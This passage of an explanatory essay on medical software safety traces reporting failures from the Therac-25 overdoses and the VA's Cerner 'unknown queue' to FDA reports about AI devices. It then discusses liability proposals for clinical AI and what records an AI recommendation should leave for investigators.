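| Hamilton, July 1985 | An apparent radiation injury | Told regulators and users of a problem, but its letter to four American clinics did not mention an injury |
| Yakima, December 1985 | A letter on January 31, 1986, about a possible overdose | Neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage; there were apparently no similar cases |
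| Tyler, March 1986 | A possible overdose | An overdose was impossible; by the Tyler physicist's account, AECL also said it knew of no overexposures |
| Tyler, April 1986 | A second apparent overdose and, the next day, how to reproduce it | Reproduced the fault and reported the accident to the FDA |

AECL's quality assurance manager later told the FDA that the company first learned of the Kennestone injury in March 1986, when it received the patient's lawsuit. He acknowledged that Still had asked "some rather odd questions" before then. But the patient filed the suit on November 13, 1985, and both an FDA reviewer and the Tyler physicist wrote that AECL received official notice that month. If they were right, AECL knew of two claimed injuries when it replied to Yakima on February 24, 1986.

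AECL's answer to the Yakima staff included two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have given an overdose. AECL also told them that nobody else had reported anything similar. The staff had no reason to doubt this, and they could not investigate the machine much further themselves.

Poor organization could explain some of this. FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about a lawsuit in Georgia. The Hamilton accident is harder to explain that way, because AECL had modified Yakima's machine in response to it. Perhaps the supervisor thought the new switches had solved the Hamilton problem and no longer considered it a similar case. If so, AECL's unproven diagnosis of the second accident, at Hamilton, made the third, at Yakima, harder to recognize.

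### Reporting duties and users' meetings

In the mid-1980s, US rules required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals did not have to report anything, even to the manufacturer. The FDA apparently did not learn about the Kennestone accident until after the Tyler accidents, and its first reports of the Tyler accidents came from the Texas health department rather than from AECL.

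The reporting gap extended to other medical devices. In November 1989 the head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that a study of the reporting system had found the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving devices in hospitals.

If the FDA had a 1 percent chance of hearing about each of six similar accidents, independently of the others, its chance of hearing about at least two, the minimum for noticing a pattern, would be about 0.15 percent. If the chance for each accident were 50 percent, the chance of hearing about at least two would be 89 percent. Serious overdoses are probably more likely to be reported than ordinary malfunctions, and the FDA did know about Hamilton in 1985, so these figures only illustrate how sharply poor reporting reduces the chance of noticing a pattern.

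In 1990 Congress required health care facilities to report incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA. Kennestone and Yakima had both contacted AECL about a possible fault. If they had also been required to report to the FDA, the agency could have had reports from three clinics before the first Tyler accident. But a reporting requirement works only if staff suspect the device. A hospital that accepted AECL's assurance that an overdose was impossible might have decided it had nothing to report.

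Users began to share information in the summer of 1986, when they formed a group and met at a medical physics conference. They discussed the Tyler accident, the extra safeguards some clinics had built, and problems that caused underdoses of 10 to 30 percent. All the users there complained about how little information they received. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumors and had no policy to "keep things quiet".

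AECL's letter of April 15 told clinics to disable the cursor-up key. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger and gave no reason for disabling the key. A clinic that read it could have thought the change was only a minor inconvenience.

In the group's first newsletter that fall, Still listed eight major problems with his machine and asked whether it relied too much on software interlocks. One problem involved the "phantom tables" that the FDA listed as a hazard the following February. The news had also spread informally to owners of the Therac-20, which led Frank Borger in Chicago to look for the same fault in that machine. But the group first met after five of the six overdoses, and none of its members knew about the counter that would cause the sixth. Only after that accident did Yakima's staff re-examine their 1985 patient and recognize her injury as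 an overdose.

### The unknown queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a different reporting problem in 2020, when its hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new record system from the company Cerner. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, describes how the system lost orders for tests, scans and appointments. Clinicians chose a destination for each order from a menu, but the system could not match some orders to the chosen destination. It accepted the clinician's signature anyway and sent the order to a holding area called the unknown queue. The clinician received no warning, and staff did not know the queue existed.

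The system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021. Although it was not giving advice, a clinician who accepts good advice from a decision-support tool still needs the resulting order to reach the right place.

Clinical reviewers attributed harm to the queue in 149 cases. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless man at risk of suicide went to the queue, so nobody scheduled the appointment. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Another patient, with uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for an appointment.

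There was about one case of harm for every 74 lost orders. VA's deputy secretary objected to including radiology orders, which made up 77 percent of the total, arguing that they had been filled. The inspector general kept them in because radiology staff had to deal with each one. If none of the harm came from radiology orders, the rate among the other orders was about one in 17.

Staff at Spokane reported lost orders four days after the launch, much sooner than anyone recognized the pattern in the Therac-25 accidents. But Cerner did not remove the unmatched destinations until September 2021, and it did not add a warning for clinicians until February 2022, more than 15 months after the first report. Until March 2022, VA could not produce its own list of the orders in the queue.

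The inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the launch, although users had mentioned it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Feds allege Cerner knew about 'flaw' that caused harm*, a draft of the report went further, alleging that Cerner knew of the flaw and neither fixed it nor told VA. The deputy secretary maintained that Cerner and VA had developed the queue together, but the clinicians who used the system did not learn about it for almost a year.

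News of the harm also met resistance inside VA. The department's health service told senior leaders about the harm in late 2021, but in April 2022 the executive director of the records program told Congress that, in the director's view, there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients. At a meeting on June 23, the director said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspector general's staff had found 522 in it that morning.

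VA OIG (2022) told Congress in July that hundreds of orders were still in the queue, although VA considered the problem resolved. The trade magazine TechNation quoted the same testimony as reporting 1,134 patient safety events related to the new system by May 2022. VA OIG (2024) later testified that VA leaders had known about users' difficulties in 2021 but had still extended the system to four more medical centers. One problem was that changes to a patient's medication list did not reliably appear at the next appointment, so a drug-interaction alert that used an outdated list would check the wrong drugs.

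### Reports about AI devices

A Reuters investigation, also published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of those reports, about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

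Neither number measures the harm done by AI. A report about an ultrasound machine on the list could concern a broken cable, and a doctor who reports a missed tumor may not mention the software. The FDA warns that adverse event reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish blame by themselves.

The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the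 injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.

In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and sued. One alleges that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool, rushed its release, and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the technology. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations.

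Acclarent denies the claims and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the increase does not settle the dispute. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the same risk per operation would produce about nine times as many reports. Publicity or lawsuits could also have made hospitals more likely to report. The two stroke cases involved the same surgeon, so they are not independent tests of the device. Surgeons can also injure an artery without navigation software.

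To find out whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version, and have comparable information about the patients and procedures. For each injury, they would also need to know whether the AI features were on and how far the displayed position was from the real one. Without this information, the reports are a good reason to investigate, but they are not enough for a surgeon to decide whether to stop using the device.

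The manufacturer often has the best evidence. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how data appeared on the screen and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. The company may be right, but it declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

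### Recalls and software outside the count

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report. Reuters described a 2025 study in which researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices. Of those recalls, 43 percent came less than a year after the FDA authorized the device. Reuters reported that this was about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

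Early recalls could mean that companies are selling products before they have found the faults, or that they watch new AI products closely and act quickly. A recall also reflects what the manufacturer thinks went wrong. After the Hamilton accident, AECL recalled the Therac-25 to change its switches, and the FDA placed the recall in a category for products that could cause temporary harm or had only a remote chance of causing serious harm. A researcher counting recalls in 1985 would have recorded this one as a switch problem that had been fixed.

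The agency also has fewer specialists to examine AI. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that one unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025, and another lost about a third of its 30 staff. Scientists in the first unit had tried to make devices fail in different clinical situations and had checked whether the devices' performance declined over time. The health department said it still applies the same standards and is recruiting.

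All these figures leave out much clinical software. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) point out in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Software that is exempt because clinicians can review its advice does not appear on the FDA's list, so Reuters could not have counted reports about it. A small number of reports about such software would therefore be very weak evidence that it is safe.

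Taylor (2026) reported in August, in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, that the private nonprofit ECRI now lets health care providers report AI-related risks through its network. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The network could fill part of the gap in reporting if it accepts reports about software outside the FDA's authority.

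ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in real hospitals. This could show how many times a device was used, which raw reports do not include. Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

Better reporting will help patients only if someone can act on the reports. Schabacker said hospitals should decide before installation who has the authority to take a device offline. Hospitals also need to decide who can restart it. The Tyler clinic restarted the Therac-25 because nobody had found a fault, and the clinic's second overdose happened four days later.

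### Human error as an explanation

Investigators who receive a good report can still stop too early. Leveson and Turner objected to naming "human error" as the cause of an accident because the label fits almost any accident. If a worn part breaks, for example, someone failed to replace it or to provide a backup. Calling this human error adds little and makes other factors easier to overlook.

At Tyler, an investigator could have written "operator entered the wrong mode" and closed the case. The statement would have been true, but the next operator who made the same slip and quickly corrected it could have caused another overdose.

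In 2022, VA's deputy secretary wrote that "the primary reason an order may go unfulfilled is human error". The inspector general disagreed. Clinicians could make the same wrong choice in either record system, but the older one warned them that the order was invalid and refused to let them sign it. The new one accepted the signature and made the order look complete, even though the order was lost.

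People are sometimes careless, but Leveson and Turner's argument implies that an investigator who finds a mistake should also ask why it seemed reasonable and why nothing stopped it from reaching the patient. Panamanian prosecutors concentrated on the physicists who had entered data on the shielding blocks in a new way, but punishing them did not make the program warn the next user.

Leveson and Turner noted that fear of liability also makes companies reluctant to reveal the details of serious mistakes. But they learned much of what they knew about the Tyler accidents from sworn testimony in lawsuits. Litigation can force people to answer questions, but a case may settle before the most important witness testifies, as happened with the Therac-25's programmer. In the TruDi cases, court orders kept Reuters from seeing some of the records.

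### Who should be liable

Doctors have a strong argument against taking all the blame when software gives wrong advice. A recommendation can look sensible but rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the American Medical Association (AMA) argues that the physician may have no way to check. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that putting all the liability on the user "seems misguided", because the developer, the vendor or the buyer may be better able to prevent the error.

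Contracts can shift liability toward doctors. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company could put such a clause in any contract, whether or not its product gave doctors a realistic chance to catch a mistake. However, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told them that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

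There is also a good case for keeping clinicians responsible. They can examine the patient, and sometimes only they can see that a recommendation makes no sense. If the law protected doctors whenever they followed the software, following it would become the safest choice for them even when they had doubts, which would strengthen automation bias. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports advice from W. Nicholson Price and colleagues that physicians learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it. Doctors have more reason to learn this if they expect to be held responsible for the result.

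US regulators have taken a similar view of discrimination. According to the AMA, a federal rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This requirement is easier to defend than a duty to prevent all such harm. In the study of the cost-prediction algorithm, researchers needed data on many patients to find the bias, and no doctor could have seen it in one patient's score.

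Too much liability could also make clinicians reject good advice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the legal standard of care (what a reasonable doctor would do) may come to include AI. A doctor could then be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

A fair rule for assigning blame would depend on what each person could have known. The pharmacist who dismissed the digoxin warning had a real chance to prevent the harm, but the operator at Tyler, who had only an unexplained code and a false dose reading, did not.

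According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA proposed a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they control little of its development and use.

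The AMA followed this in November with a call for state and federal laws, which Bettelheim and Owens summarize:

- Physicians would be protected when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product would answer for the harmful errors that result.
- AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

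The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in shifting liability away from them. Still, making companies pay for errors they could have prevented gives them a reason to prevent such errors, and compulsory insurance would let an injured patient collect even from a small company.

The hardest phrase to apply would be "as intended". Many products are intended for use with a clinician's independent review. If a doctor misses an error, the vendor could argue that the doctor did not review the advice properly and so did not use the product as intended. Doctors would then lose the protection in the cases where they most needed it. A law could avoid this by requiring the vendor to show that a competent clinician, with the information on the screen and the time available, would usually have caught the error. Vendors would need to test that before selling the product.

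### What an AI recommendation should leave behind

Nobody can apply such a rule without knowing what the software did. The Kennestone clinic had no printout of the treatment. Staff at Yakima had thrown away the blocking trays before they realized that the first patient's stripes were abnormal. Hager could reproduce the Tyler fault because the operator remembered her keystrokes, but a doctor who sees dozens of recommendations a day is unlikely to remember one from last month.

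An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software and model version, settings, and any standing instructions to a language model | Whether other patients received advice from the same system |
| Every input, with its source and time | Whether the software had current, complete information |
| The full output as it appeared on the screen, including warnings | What the clinician could have known |
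| Failed requests and alerts that the software withheld | Whether advice was missing |
| The clinician's response, its time, and any reason given | Whether the clinician accepted, changed or dismissed the advice |
| The final order and the treatment given | Whether the advice reached the patient |

The earlier example of outdated kidney results shows why it matters to log the inputs. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the clinician ordered the dose the software recommended. An investigator who opened the chart the next day would see the 1 p.m. report of kidney failure above the order and might conclude that the clinician had ignored it. A log of the inputs would show that the software had used the 6 a.m. result, and a log of the screen would show whether the software had displayed the time of that result. The clinician might still share responsibility for not checking the chart, but the hospital would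 also know that it had to copy laboratory data more often.

Systems that use language models need fuller records than systems that use fixed rules, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time and an investigator cannot rely on asking it again. The log would have to include the original answer, the whole conversation, and any documents the software retrieved. It should also identify the exact model version, which the supplier would have to keep available for testing. Even then, rerunning the case might show how often the model makes the mistake but not why.

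The AMA reports that US rules require developers of record systems to make certain information about their AI available to users. In June 2026 the AMA also adopted a policy of working toward standards for how decision-support tools attribute their evidence and how developers validate them. Information about a product helps a hospital choose it, but an investigator also needs a record of what the product did for a particular patient.

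The hospital should keep its own copy, since the vendor may be a defendant. Until March 2022, VA needed Cerner's help to list the orders in the unknown queue. Storing text would cost little, since a hospital that saved 10,000 recommendations a day at 50 kilobytes each would need about 180 gigabytes a year, though scans would take much more. Protecting patients' privacy and finding staff to examine the records would probably cost more than storing them.

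Clinicians may object that a detailed log of their decisions could be used against them. It could also clear them, as in the kidney example if the screen had hidden the age of the result. An investigator would still have to talk to the people involved, because the log would be incomplete. For example, a doctor may have rejected a recommendation because the patient looked much worse than expected from the numbers, but never typed that reason.
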